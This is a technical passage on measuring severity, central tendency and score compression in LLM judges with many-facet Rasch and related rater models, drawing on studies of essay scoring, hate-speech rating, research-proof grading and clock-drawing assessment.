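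Whether a judge looks lenient can depend on the reference point, as in the ten-essay example. Jiao and colleagues' study of Chinese texts used ten models, all now old, whose severity for overall scores ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. On this scale, ChatGPT 3.5 looks lenient and ChatGPT 4, at 0.02, looks neutral. But the two human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81, and all ten models were harsher than their average of about −0.5.

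Each severity estimate has a standard error, which shrinks as the judge scores more work. On the German exam, the standard error was 0.15 logits for a rater with 204 ratings and 0.30 for a rater with 60. The standard error of the difference between two judges is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the Chinese study, each judge's standard error was 0.11, so the gap of 0.75 between Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI o1 is 4.8 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.16 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro is about as large as its standard error.

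The study's small standard errors don't make up for its sample of only 30 students. In the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn readers not to use the study to rank models.

The usual standard errors also assume that ratings are independent once the Rasch model has accounted for quality and severity. An LLM judge that returns five sub-scores in one reply may violate this assumption through halo. Sunkavalli therefore resampled whole essays with replacement 1,000 times and measured how much the severity estimates varied between samples.

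### Infit and outfit

The model predicts some randomness in every judge's scores, and fit statistics compare the predicted amount with the actual amount. Let x be the score a judge gave, E the expected score and V the variance that the model predicts for that score. Then

outfit = average of (x − E)² / V

infit = sum of (x − E)² / sum of V

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of 1. Outfit divides each squared residual by its predicted variance and then averages the results, so one surprising score can raise it sharply. Infit gives less weight to ratings with little predicted variance.

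Suppose the neutral judge scores 99 works of quality 0, with exactly as much randomness as the model predicts, and then gives a 3 to a work of quality 4. The expected score for that work is 4.87, with a variance of only 0.12, so the squared residual is 29 times as large as predicted. This one rating raises the judge's outfit to 1.28 but its infit to only 1.05.

High infit values suggest erratic scoring. Low values mean the ratings are more predictable than the Rasch model predicts, which can result from central tendency, halo, or raters copying each other. Linacre considers values from 0.5 to 1.5 useful, while other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. Among the raters of the Chinese texts, three language models had infit values between 1.36 and 1.41 for overall scores, and the two humans had the lowest values, 0.58 and 0.60.

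Severity alone does not cause misfit. The harshest rater on the German exam, at 2.40 logits, had an infit of 0.93, because the model can predict harsh scores if the rater is consistently harsh. A good fit statistic is therefore not evidence that a judge's scores are at the right level.

In Sunkavalli's analysis of the Portuguese essays, infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, which means the scores were much more predictable than the model assumes. Sunkavalli attributes this to strong dependence among the ratings, the same pattern the study measures as halo, and treats the model as a description of the data. The severity results also appear in the raw averages, so they do not depend on how well the model fits.

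### LLM judges of essays are mostly harsh

On the Portuguese essays, 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored lower on average than the human reference. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above it on the 0-to-1,000 scale, while the harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. The 219-point gap between them equals 2.72 logits and is larger than a full rubric step on each of the five sub-scores. Correlation with the human scores does not show this gap, since it was slightly higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (.53) than for Llama 3.3 70B (.50).

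The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may not match official ENEM marking. If the websites' graders were generous, the judges would look harsher than they are. The spread between judges would not change, since it does not depend on the zero point.

At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite was so severe that 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on its scores. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge would not help much, because it reduces random variation but not severity. Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved the average score by no more than 9 points for any of the 11 judges tested.

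On the English essays, all 11 judges were harsher than the two trained human raters on each of the four sets. Averaged over the sets, the gap ranged from 12% of the score range for Nova 2 Lite to 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On one set, Sunkavalli counted a score of at least 4 out of 6 from the second human rater as a pass. The share of all essays that the second rater passed but another rater failed was 4% for the first human rater and between 11% and 86% for the LLM judges, with a median of 66%.

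Sunkavalli also compares how much judges and people differ in severity. The most and least severe judges were 15% to 33% of the score range apart, depending on the set, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gap between the extremes of 11 judges will usually be larger than the gap between two. Sunkavalli therefore also compares standard deviations, and the standard deviation for the judges is still 8 to 15 times that implied by the two raters.

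LLM judges vary far more in severity than the raters of the English essays, but trained raters do not always agree closely either. The harshest and most lenient of the 18 raters on the German exam were 4.64 logits apart. On a scale from 2 to 5, the harshest would give a candidate of average ability 3.00 on average, and the most lenient would give 4.23. That gap is 41% of the score range, which is larger than the gap among the LLM judges on any of the English sets. Correlation can hide differences in severity between people too. Two of the German exam raters had a correlation of .66, although they gave the same level to only 24% of the 21 essays they both marked, and the same rater was more lenient every time they differed.

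Harshness also cannot explain all of the Portuguese scores. It lowers the expected score of every essay, yet the judges scored the weakest fifth generously. Those generous scores must have another cause, such as central tendency or errors in the human scores.

### Rubric wording and model versions

Sunkavalli tested whether rewording the rubric changed the order of judges by severity, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than chance. For the Portuguese rubric τ was .89, so about 19 of every 20 pairs of judges stayed in the same order. For the English rubric it was .56, so more than a fifth of the pairs changed places. Claims that one judge is harsher than another on the English essays therefore hold only for a particular wording of the rubric. The overall spread in severity was more stable, falling from 33% to 26% of the score range on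 the one set for which Sunkavalli reports it.

A judge's severity also depends on the form of the rubric. When 11 judges gave the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five sub-scores, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A severity estimate from one rubric may therefore be of little use for another, even with the same judge and essays.

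The provider may replace the model even if a developer keeps the rubric fixed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. One pair spans two generations of Meta's Llama, and the other four are each successive versions within a family.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
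| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

All five shifts in average score were larger than chance would produce. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so a developer can't predict the next one. The correlation never fell, and judged by that figure alone, the move to Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a slight improvement. But if a school had switched to it between two exams, its students' average score would have dropped by 133 points even if they wrote just as well. QWK, which is sensitive to the level of scores, did fall with the move to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

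QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected version changes to shift severity and leave QWK almost unchanged. QWK is still a poor check for severity shifts because it does not show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. A more direct test is to have both versions score the same essays and compare the averages. With 20 essays, this test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift would need about 100 essays.

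These results apply to models as one cloud platform served them. A change in the platform's software could also have contributed, and the study could not separate its effect from that of a change in the model. The platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 judges scored the English essays.

### Hate speech: readier to flag than people

Sachdeva and Boudol studied a task in which a high score means the text is worse. Their data were social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence against it. Nine models answered the same questions about 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. Because of the anchoring, any overall difference in rating level between models and people had to appear as severity.

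In this model, a rater with low severity gives high hatefulness scores readily. All nine language models were less severe than the median human, with estimates from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. They are lenient in rater-effect terms, although a person whose comment they flag would probably call them strict.

Across a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index flagged comments less readily (r = .52). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several possible reasons, including better judgment, changes in training over time and the spread of reasoning models, but the correlation doesn't show which of them are right. Severity estimates for old models may therefore be a poor guide to new ones.

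Severity also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers put the question about genocide first and the one about general sentiment last, most models flagged comments less readily. The four least capable of the nine models shifted by 0.27 to 0.61 logits, and these changes were statistically significant. Asking each question separately made little difference to most models, but it lowered the severity of MiniMax M2.5 from −0.40 to −1.03.

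A single severity value can hide large differences between questions. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about an immigrant, 65% of human raters but only 22% of the models said it was dehumanizing. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpreted the severe questions more literally. Severity also varied with the target of a comment. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful.

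Essay scoring shows similar differences between criteria. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that an LLM matched a human expert in overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. In the Chinese study, DeepSeek V3 was at −0.30 logits on task completion and 0.54 on language use, relative to the average rater on each. A judge that looks neutral overall can therefore compress scores on one criterion if its leniency there pushes good work against the top of the scale.

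### Research mathematics: scores near the ceiling

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a ceiling effect. Four models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each original problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models, and five of the ten were wrong. The prompt reserved a 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution and asked for a 1 or 2 if a solution was largely incorrect.

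Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much of the scale, while two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family gave scores concentrated near 10, especially the larger one, Qwen3-235B. Half the solutions were wrong, so the Qwen judges were too lenient by the standard of their own rubric.

They still distinguished good solutions from bad ones about as well as the other judges. The chance that a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 69% for Qwen3-235B and 69% and 71% for the two GPT-OSS judges. Averaging helps explain this, because Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution and used the mean score. In the earlier example, 71% of the lenient judge's scores for one work were 5s, compared with 88% for the other. A single score would usually be the same for both works, but an average of 64 would usually separate them. A developer who runs the judge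 only once on each solution can expect many more ties.

Son and colleagues also report that each Qwen judge scored 53% of wrong solutions above its own average score for the problem, and they treat this as overconfidence. Part of it may come from the shape of the score distribution. If most scores are near 10 and a few are very low, the low scores pull the average down and most solutions score above it. The concentration near 10 is better evidence of leniency. Without fitting a rater model, though, one can't tell whether these judges are generous at every level or just have an unusually low threshold for a 10.

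The direction of the error therefore depends on both the task and the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 147 points below the human reference and was harsh on the English ones, but it gave higher hatefulness scores than the median human. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient on the Portuguese essays and harsh on the English ones, and it flagged comments more readily than the other eight models. Qwen3-32B was harsh on essays in both languages, while two other Qwen3 models scored incorrect proofs near 10.

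The Qwen judges' leniency toward wrong proofs does not fit a general tendency to judge unfavourably, though such a tendency could explain the low essay scores and high hatefulness scores in the first two tasks. With compression, a harsh essay judge risks losing distinctions among weak essays first, while a lenient proof judge risks losing them first among the best solutions.

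## How rater models represent and detect central tendency

Severity shifts all of a judge's expected scores in the same direction. A judge with central tendency scores weak work too high and strong work too low, which no single severity value can reproduce. If a model has only a severity parameter, the two errors cancel out, so the judge looks neutral and the model treats the errors as random. Some extensions of the many-facet Rasch model add a parameter for central tendency. In an older approach, analysts fit the basic model and check its residuals for a pattern.

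### Wider thresholds

The simplest extension gives each judge its own thresholds:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold(judge, k)

The neutral judge in the earlier example had thresholds at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2 logits. Suppose a central judge has thresholds twice as far from zero, at −4, −1.4, 1.4 and 4. A 3 is then its most likely score for any work with a quality between −1.4 and 1.4 logits, and a work needs a quality of 4 logits before a score of 5 is as likely as a score of 4.

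For a work of quality 1, the central judge's log-odds at the four thresholds are 5, 2.4, −0.4 and −3. These give the five scores weights of 1, 148, 1,636, 1,097 and 55 relative to a score of 1, and the expected score is 3.36. The expected score for a work of quality 0 is still 3.00, so the gap between the two works is 0.36 points, compared with 0.71 for the neutral judge. The table compares expected scores over a wider range of quality.

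| Quality of work | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 1.32 | 1.70 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 3.71 | 4.30 | 4.68 |
| Judge lenient by 1 logit | 1.70 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 3.71 | 4.30 | 4.68 | 4.87 |
| Central judge | 1.90 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 3.36 | 3.74 | 4.10 |

The lenient judge's row is the neutral judge's row shifted one place to the left. The central judge's row is flatter, so shifting the neutral judge's row cannot produce it.

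The central judge is also more repeatable. It gives a 3 to the work of quality 0 in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for the neutral judge. Anyone who tests judges by running them several times on the same text would therefore prefer the central one.

Separate thresholds add three parameters per judge on a five-point scale, and a judge that hardly ever gives a 1 provides little data for estimating its lowest threshold. In 2018 Jin and Wang proposed a model with only one extra parameter per judge, ω, which multiplies a shared set of thresholds. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, write a version of it as

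log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − ω × threshold(k)

The neutral judge has an ω of 1 and the central judge an ω of 2. A value below 1 means the judge overuses the ends of the scale. Because ω stretches both ends by the same factor, it can't describe a judge that avoids 5s but gives 1s freely, whereas separate thresholds can.

Eckes and Jin applied this model to the German exam with 307 candidates. Estimates of ω ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. Two raters had nearly the same severity (0.03 and −0.20 logits), but the first had an ω of 1.27 and a score standard deviation of 0.76, while the second had an ω of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 1.01. In a second set of essays with 12 raters, ω ranged from 0.80 to 1.32 and had no significant correlation with severity. Human raters can be equally severe and still differ in how much of the scale they use.

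The highest estimate is less convincing. It belongs to a rater whose scores averaged 4.52 on a scale that ends at 5, which does not suggest overuse of the middle. That rater's ω also has a standard error of 0.30, about twice as large as any other rater's. When nearly all of a rater's scores lie at one end, the data contain little information about how the rater uses the rest of the scale.

Adding ω barely changed the candidates' estimated abilities (the two sets of estimates correlated at .997), but it moved them an average of four places in the ranking and as many as 24. If a course admitted the top 20, three of those admitted under the model with ω would not have been admitted under the severity-only model.

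### Slopes and hidden true scores

Generalised models, such as the one Uto and Ueno published in 2020, give each judge a slope, a, that multiplies everything on the right:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = a × (quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold(k))

(The full versions also have a slope for each criterion.) A low judge slope means that the judge's scores depend less on quality and more on chance. If the neutral judge's slope falls from 1 to 0.5, the expected gap between works at 0 and 1 logits shrinks from 0.71 to 0.58 points. Its scores also become more scattered, and the work of quality 0 gets a 1 or a 5 18% of the time instead of 6%. The central judge also compresses scores, but it is more predictable and gives that work a 1 or a 5 less than 1% of the time.

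The slope alone is a poor measure of central tendency. Quality minus twice the threshold equals 2 × (half the quality minus the threshold), so the central judge behaves like one that halves each difference in quality but has a slope of 2. The halving flattens its scores and the steeper slope sharpens them, so the estimated slope may show little sign of central tendency.

Hierarchical rater models split scoring into two stages. As *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) explains, one level uses a model such as the Rasch model to give the probability that a work belongs to each "true" category. The other level describes how a rater turns the true category into a score. A common version gives score k to a work in category c with a probability proportional to

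exp(−(k − c − shift)² / (2 × spread²))

The shift represents leniency or severity, and the spread represents inconsistency. Like the basic Rasch model, this version cannot represent central tendency, because a single shift cannot move both high and low scores toward the middle. *A new item response theory model for rater centrality* (Qiu, Chiu and colleagues) therefore adds a parameter for central tendency to the hierarchical model and estimates it alongside severity and inconsistency.

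Signal-detection versions describe the second stage as a noisy impression that the rater compares with a set of cut-offs:

P(score ≤ k) = F(cut-off(k) − d × c)

F is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and d measures how well the rater tells neighbouring categories apart. With d = 4 and cut-offs at 6, 10, 14 and 18, a rater gives a 5 to 88% of the works that belong in category 5. A central rater with the same d might have cut-offs at 4, 10, 14 and 20. It needs more evidence to give an extreme score, so it gives a 5 to only 50% of those works.

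The two-stage structure also affects how much an analyst can learn from many raters. In the many-facet Rasch model, each extra rating makes the estimate of an essay's quality more precise, without limit. In a hierarchical model, extra ratings can only show which category the essay belongs to, so some uncertainty about the writer's ability remains. This is a sensible caution for LLM judges, since adding a dozen more is easy.

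### Signs of central tendency in a basic Rasch analysis

Most published analyses use the basic model, and researchers check for central tendency in four ways. The scores of a judge with central tendency should have a small standard deviation. Its infit and outfit should be low, because a judge that keeps giving 3s is predictable. Its residuals (the actual score minus the expected score) should correlate negatively with its expected scores, because the residuals are positive for weak work and negative for strong work. Finally, if the analyst lets each judge have its own thresholds, the standard deviation of this judge's thresholds should be large.

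The next table shows these statistics for four invented judges. Each scores a large batch with equal numbers of works at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits. The expected scores come from the neutral judge's thresholds. The sharp judge has a slope of 2 and the noisy judge a slope of 0.5.

| Judge | SD of scores | Infit | Correlation of residuals with expected scores | SD of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
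| Neutral | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Central | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.57 | 3.00 |
| Sharp | 1.18 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.61 |
| Noisy | 1.26 | 1.69 | −0.17 | 1.39 |

Low infit alone cannot show whether a judge is central or just accurate. The sharp judge follows quality more closely than the model expects, so its residuals are small and its infit is 0.58. The central judge's infit of 0.89 and outfit of 0.95 are both unremarkable. An analyst who reads low infit as central tendency would therefore flag the most accurate of the four judges and miss the central one. Jiao and colleagues also take low infit as a sign of central tendency.

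The central judge's infit is close to 1 because two effects offset each other. Its scores for any one work vary less than the model predicts, which lowers infit, but its scores for weak and strong work also differ from the expected scores, which raises it. The balance depends on the quality of the works in the batch. The same judge would have an infit of 0.49 if every work had a quality of 0, and 2.55 if half the works were at −3 and half at 3.

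This dependence helps explain why simulation studies disagreed. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, cite one study in which raters simulated to be central had average infit values between 0.35 and 0.48, and another in which they had values above 1. Jin and Eckes then simulated 25 raters with known values of ω, each scoring 80 performances on four criteria. When the criteria had difficulties of −1 and 1 logits, infit correlated with ω at −.71, the direction textbooks predict. The correlation was −.04 with difficulties of −1.5 and 1.5, and .60 with −2 and 2. The most central rater's average infit rose from 0.90 to 1.45 across the three conditions. Criterion difficulty enters the model the same way quality does, so a judge that gives 3s on both easy and hard criteria makes large errors on each.

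The other three statistics were almost unaffected. In all three conditions, the residual correlation and the threshold spread each correlated with ω at .98 in absolute value, and the standard deviation of scores at .93 or more. The design favored these three statistics because Jin and Eckes generated central tendency only by stretching thresholds.

Earlier simulations by Edward Wolfe, Tian Song and their colleagues created central raters in other ways and reached similar conclusions. In a 2015 study that Jin and Eckes summarise, Wolfe and Song varied the number of categories, the strength of central tendency and the share of raters who showed it. The residual correlation wrongly flagged few raters and missed few central ones, and it did better than infit, threshold spread and rater slope. In a dissertation supervised by Wolfe, *Detecting Rater Centrality Effect Using Simulation Methods and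 Rasch Measurement Analysis*, Yue (2011) also recommended residual correlations and found that fit statistics and slopes were insensitive to centrality. All the statistics detected more central raters when every response had a second score than when only 10% did.

Song and Wolfe found that threshold spread had low error rates when severity, central tendency and inaccuracy occurred together, and Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, found that missing ratings hardly affected it. But on the real German essays, threshold spread's correlation with ω was .99 in one set and only .72 in the other. The residual correlation was more consistent, correlating with ω at −.77 and −.71.

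The basic model assumes that different ratings of one text are independent, which is a further concern for LLM ratings. In *Rater effect comparability in local independence and rater bundle models*, Wolfe and Song analysed real ratings with the basic model and with one that allows for dependence between ratings. The second model diagnosed severity more accurately, but the two models gave consistent indicators of central tendency. This is encouraging for applying these indicators to LLM judges, though the dependence between their ratings may be much stronger.

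The plain standard deviation deserves more use with LLM judges than it gets with human raters. Yue objects that a small standard deviation can mean either central tendency or little random error, as the sharp and noisy judges in the table show on a small scale. Jin and Eckes add that human raters often mark different essays, so one rater's scores may vary less because the essays did. This second problem disappears when every judge scores every text. If one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.80 and the others' have 1.20 on the same texts, that judge is at least worth a closer look.

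### A panel that compresses together

All four statistics compare a judge with the rest of the panel. If every judge on a panel had thresholds at −4, −1.4, 1.4 and 4, the software would estimate those values as the shared thresholds and compute the expected scores from them. Every judge would then have an infit of about 1 and a residual correlation of about 0, and no judge's threshold spread would stand out. The wide thresholds would appear in the output, but the ratings could not show that they were too wide for the rubric. Wolfe, Jiao and Song (2015) similarly warn in *A Family of Rater Accuracy Models* that Rasch models, which take no account of true scores, may mislead when a trend runs through all the ratings.

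The ω model has the same limitation. Doubling every judge's ω and halving every threshold leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale. Eckes and Jin had no expert rater to serve as a reference, and they set the average ω to 1. Suppose an analyst does the same with nine LLM judges whose true ω is 2 and one human whose true ω is 1. The estimates are then 1.05 for the judges and 0.53 for the human, so the human appears to favour extreme scores. Fixing the human's ω at 1 instead gives the judges their true value of 2. The analyst therefore has to include a human rater and also set that human as the standard.

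Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that a panel's internal consistency is a poor indicator of its agreement with people. They had 17 open-weight language models score 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the language models' ratings and another to the human ratings.

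The separation reliability was .948 for the LLM judges and .859 for the eight humans. This statistic estimates the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences between summaries, as the panel sees them, rather than measurement error. A larger panel automatically raises the figure. By the standard formula for changing the number of raters, eight of the LLM judges would reach about .90. Both the formula and the model treat the judges' errors as independent, so any mistakes the judges share count as real differences in quality.

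Yet the LLM panel's quality estimates correlated with the human ones at only .372. Measurement error explains little of this low correlation, because the usual correction, dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises it only to .41. Much of what the LLM judges agreed on was therefore different from what the eight people had rated.

The low rank correlation may be due largely to the human raters. When Cong and colleagues kept all eight humans but only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose only from .371 to .408. When they also dropped the crowd workers, leaving three experts, it rose to .688. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that LLM judges rate summaries poorly. It is better evidence that high separation reliability cannot show whether they rate well, since that reliability would have been .948 whichever humans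 the researchers chose.

The study also doesn't measure compression. A correlation doesn't depend on the spread of either set of estimates, and separate Rasch analyses produce separate logit scales, each with a unit that depends on how random that panel's ratings are. A panel of very consistent judges spreads the same summaries over more logits than a panel of erratic judges.

The LLM judges' disagreements did not predict human disagreements well either. Cong and colleagues averaged the size of the residuals for each summary on each criterion, and this average correlated at only .145 between the judges and the humans. The judges' residuals were unusually large for consistency with the article, while the humans' were unusually large for coherence. If people reviewed only the cases on which LLM judges disagree, they would therefore miss many cases that people find hard, as well as any on which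 the judges agree on a wrong score.

Anchoring, which Sachdeva and Boudol used to compare severity, avoids the problem of separate scales. In their model, the LLM ratings determine only the last two terms:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = human quality − human difficulty − judge's severity − threshold(k)

If all the judges avoided the ends of the scale, the thresholds in this equation would be farther apart than those estimated from human ratings of the same comments. The equation has one set of thresholds for all the judges, so it can't show which of them compress more unless each judge gets its own set, or its own ω. The human values also have to be precise, because with only a few ratings per text, regression to the mean would make an accurate judge seem to avoid the ends of the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's severity comparison had more than 200 ratings for each comment.

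A scale built from LLM ratings alone, using a larger set of comments, ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of .916. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale, while the milder questions had similar spacing on both. A developer who checked only the order of the comments would have missed this difference.

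A model can use true scores and still miss central tendency. Wolfe and colleagues tested two models that first convert each rating into a measure of its accuracy, based on its distance from the true score. These models detected severity and inaccuracy but could not tell them apart, and they did not detect central tendency. The ordinary Rasch models distinguished all three. The accuracy-based models probably missed central tendency because it is a pattern in the direction of errors across the scale, and a measure of accuracy discards that direction.

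### Should the model fit the data?

Researchers disagree about whether to add these parameters. Sachdeva and Boudol describe the Rasch tradition, in which the data must fit a model chosen in advance. Poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept, so the analyst should not remove it by changing the model. On this view, a judge's central tendency is a reason to rewrite the prompt or replace the judge.

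Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, object that the many-facet Rasch model assumes raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic. Their model has thresholds and a slope for each rater, and a bias for each combination of rater and person rated. It also has terms that let a score depend on the previous person rated or on how long the rater has been working.

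A model can give raters separate thresholds and still be a Rasch model. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* shows how to estimate a separate set of thresholds for every combination of rater and criterion within the many-facet Rasch model. Eckes and Jin also count the ω model as a facets model, but they exclude models with rater slopes.

Including slopes in a model can change how it ranks essays. Suppose the sharp judge gives essay A a 4 and essay B a 2, and the noisy judge gives A a 2 and B a 4. Both essays have a total of 6, so any model without slopes gives them the same estimated quality, whatever the judges' severities and thresholds. A model with slopes weights each score by the judge's slope, which is 2 for the sharp judge and 0.5 for the noisy one. It ranks A higher because A's weighted total is 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 and B's is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

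When every judge scores every text, correcting for severity or central tendency therefore changes the distances between texts but never their order. The German candidates changed rank because most essays had scores from only two of the 18 raters, and some candidates' raters kept closer to the middle of the scale than other candidates' raters did. LLM panels usually have complete data, so only slopes can change how they rank texts.

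Slopes, which measure how strongly a rater's scores respond to differences in quality, are the parameters most vulnerable to shared errors. Without an outside reference, the model can estimate a rater's slope only from how closely its scores follow the panel's estimate of quality. It therefore gives a steeper slope and more weight to a judge that shares the panel's mistakes than to one that disagrees because it alone is right.

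## Whether LLM judges avoid the ends of the scale

When a whole panel of judges shares a central tendency, comparing the judges with one another won't reveal it. The most useful evidence therefore compares them with something outside the panel, such as human scores or measured performance. Most studies that do this find compression, but seldom equally at both ends of the scale. More often, judges avoid the top scores and are harsh overall, or avoid the bottom scores and are generous overall.

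### Clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. The drawing gets a score from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). For *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took drawings from a national survey of Americans aged 65 and over. They picked 100 drawings for each human score except 0, which only 97 drawings had. They then had four language models score the drawings, using a few words describing each level. For comparison, they trained vision models on other drawings from the survey.

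Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, GPT-5 gave only 34 (35%) a 0 and gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 with a human score of 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Yet 92% of all its scores were within one point of the human score, about the same as the 91% for the best trained model. Average error can also hide this problem. A judge that scored every 0 as a 1 and every 5 as a 4, but made no other mistakes, would have an average error of 0.33 on this sample, lower than the trained model's 0.52.

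GPT-5's errors at the two ends of the scale seem to have different causes. It gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that humans scored 0 but to only 2 of the 100 they scored 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but gave 0s too rarely. The signal-detection model described earlier predicts that, with a cut-off halfway between the groups, GPT-5 would give a 0 to about 84% of the zeros and 16% of the ones. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the fives and 26 of the fours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can give a 5 but tends not to when a drawing deserves one. But if it were only giving 5s too rarely, it would still have given more of them to the fives than to the fours. Either GPT-5 could not distinguish fours from fives or the human scores were unreliable there, and moving a cut-off would fix neither problem.

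Errors in the human scores affect the trained model's results too, so comparing the two models partly controls for them. GPT-5's slope was slightly lower, by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 also erred toward the centre on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. However, the published error figures imply that GPT-5 misscored about 57% of the drawings and the trained model about 42%. Roughly 60% of each model's errors were therefore toward the centre, and GPT-5 had more of them mainly because it made more errors overall.

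The other language models were also harsh. The study counts a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment. Of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, GPT-5 scored 81% above 3, but GPT-5.4 scored only 45% above 3, Claude Sonnet 4 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28%. A judge that merely avoided the top score would turn a 5 into a 4, which is still above 3, so the last three models must often have taken off more than avoiding the top score would explain.

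Zhang and colleagues also tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. The other removed all medical terms and presented the task as judging image quality.

| Prompt | Zeros scored 0 | Fives scored 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

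The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but little at the bottom. On 386 drawings from Thai patients, GPT-5 with the original prompt again tended to score weak drawings too high and strong ones too low.

### Essays by learners of English

Rao and Callison-Burch compared five judges with trained raters. The judges had slopes of 0.29 to 0.44, too low for errors in the human ratings to explain fully. But they avoided only the top of the five-point scale. Individual raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25% of their ratings, while no judge did so in more than about 4%. The raters gave a 1 in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, but each judge gave a 1 between 30 and 376 times in about half as many ratings.

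The separate scores for each trait suggest that harshness doesn't fully explain the compression, although these judges were clearly harsh and harshness alone can compress scores in the Rasch model. The judges scored cohesion about 0.3 levels below the average human rating and grammar between 0.8 and 1.7 levels below it, yet the five slopes averaged 0.34 on both traits. If harshness were the main cause, the grammar slopes should have been much lower.

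Rao and Callison-Burch also added one level to every score. This raised exact agreement with the human labels from 13–30% to 47–60%. The two raters agreed exactly with each other 51% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the judges scoring too low overall, but adding a constant doesn't change the slope, except where scores hit the top of the scale.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested older open-weight models on far more essays. They report QWK, average bias and standard deviations instead of slopes, but those figures determine the slope:

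slope = QWK × (SD(judge)² + SD(reference)² + bias²) / (2 × SD(reference)²)

Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 24,728 essays by American students from 1 to 6. With a short prompt that gave only the scale, its QWK was 0.533, its bias was −0.39 and its standard deviation was 0.72, against 1.01 for the human scores. These figures give a slope of about 0.44. With the full rubric, the slope rose to about 0.55. The implied correlation with the human scores was about 0.6 with both prompts, so the rubric widened the spread of the model's scores without improving its ordering of the essays.

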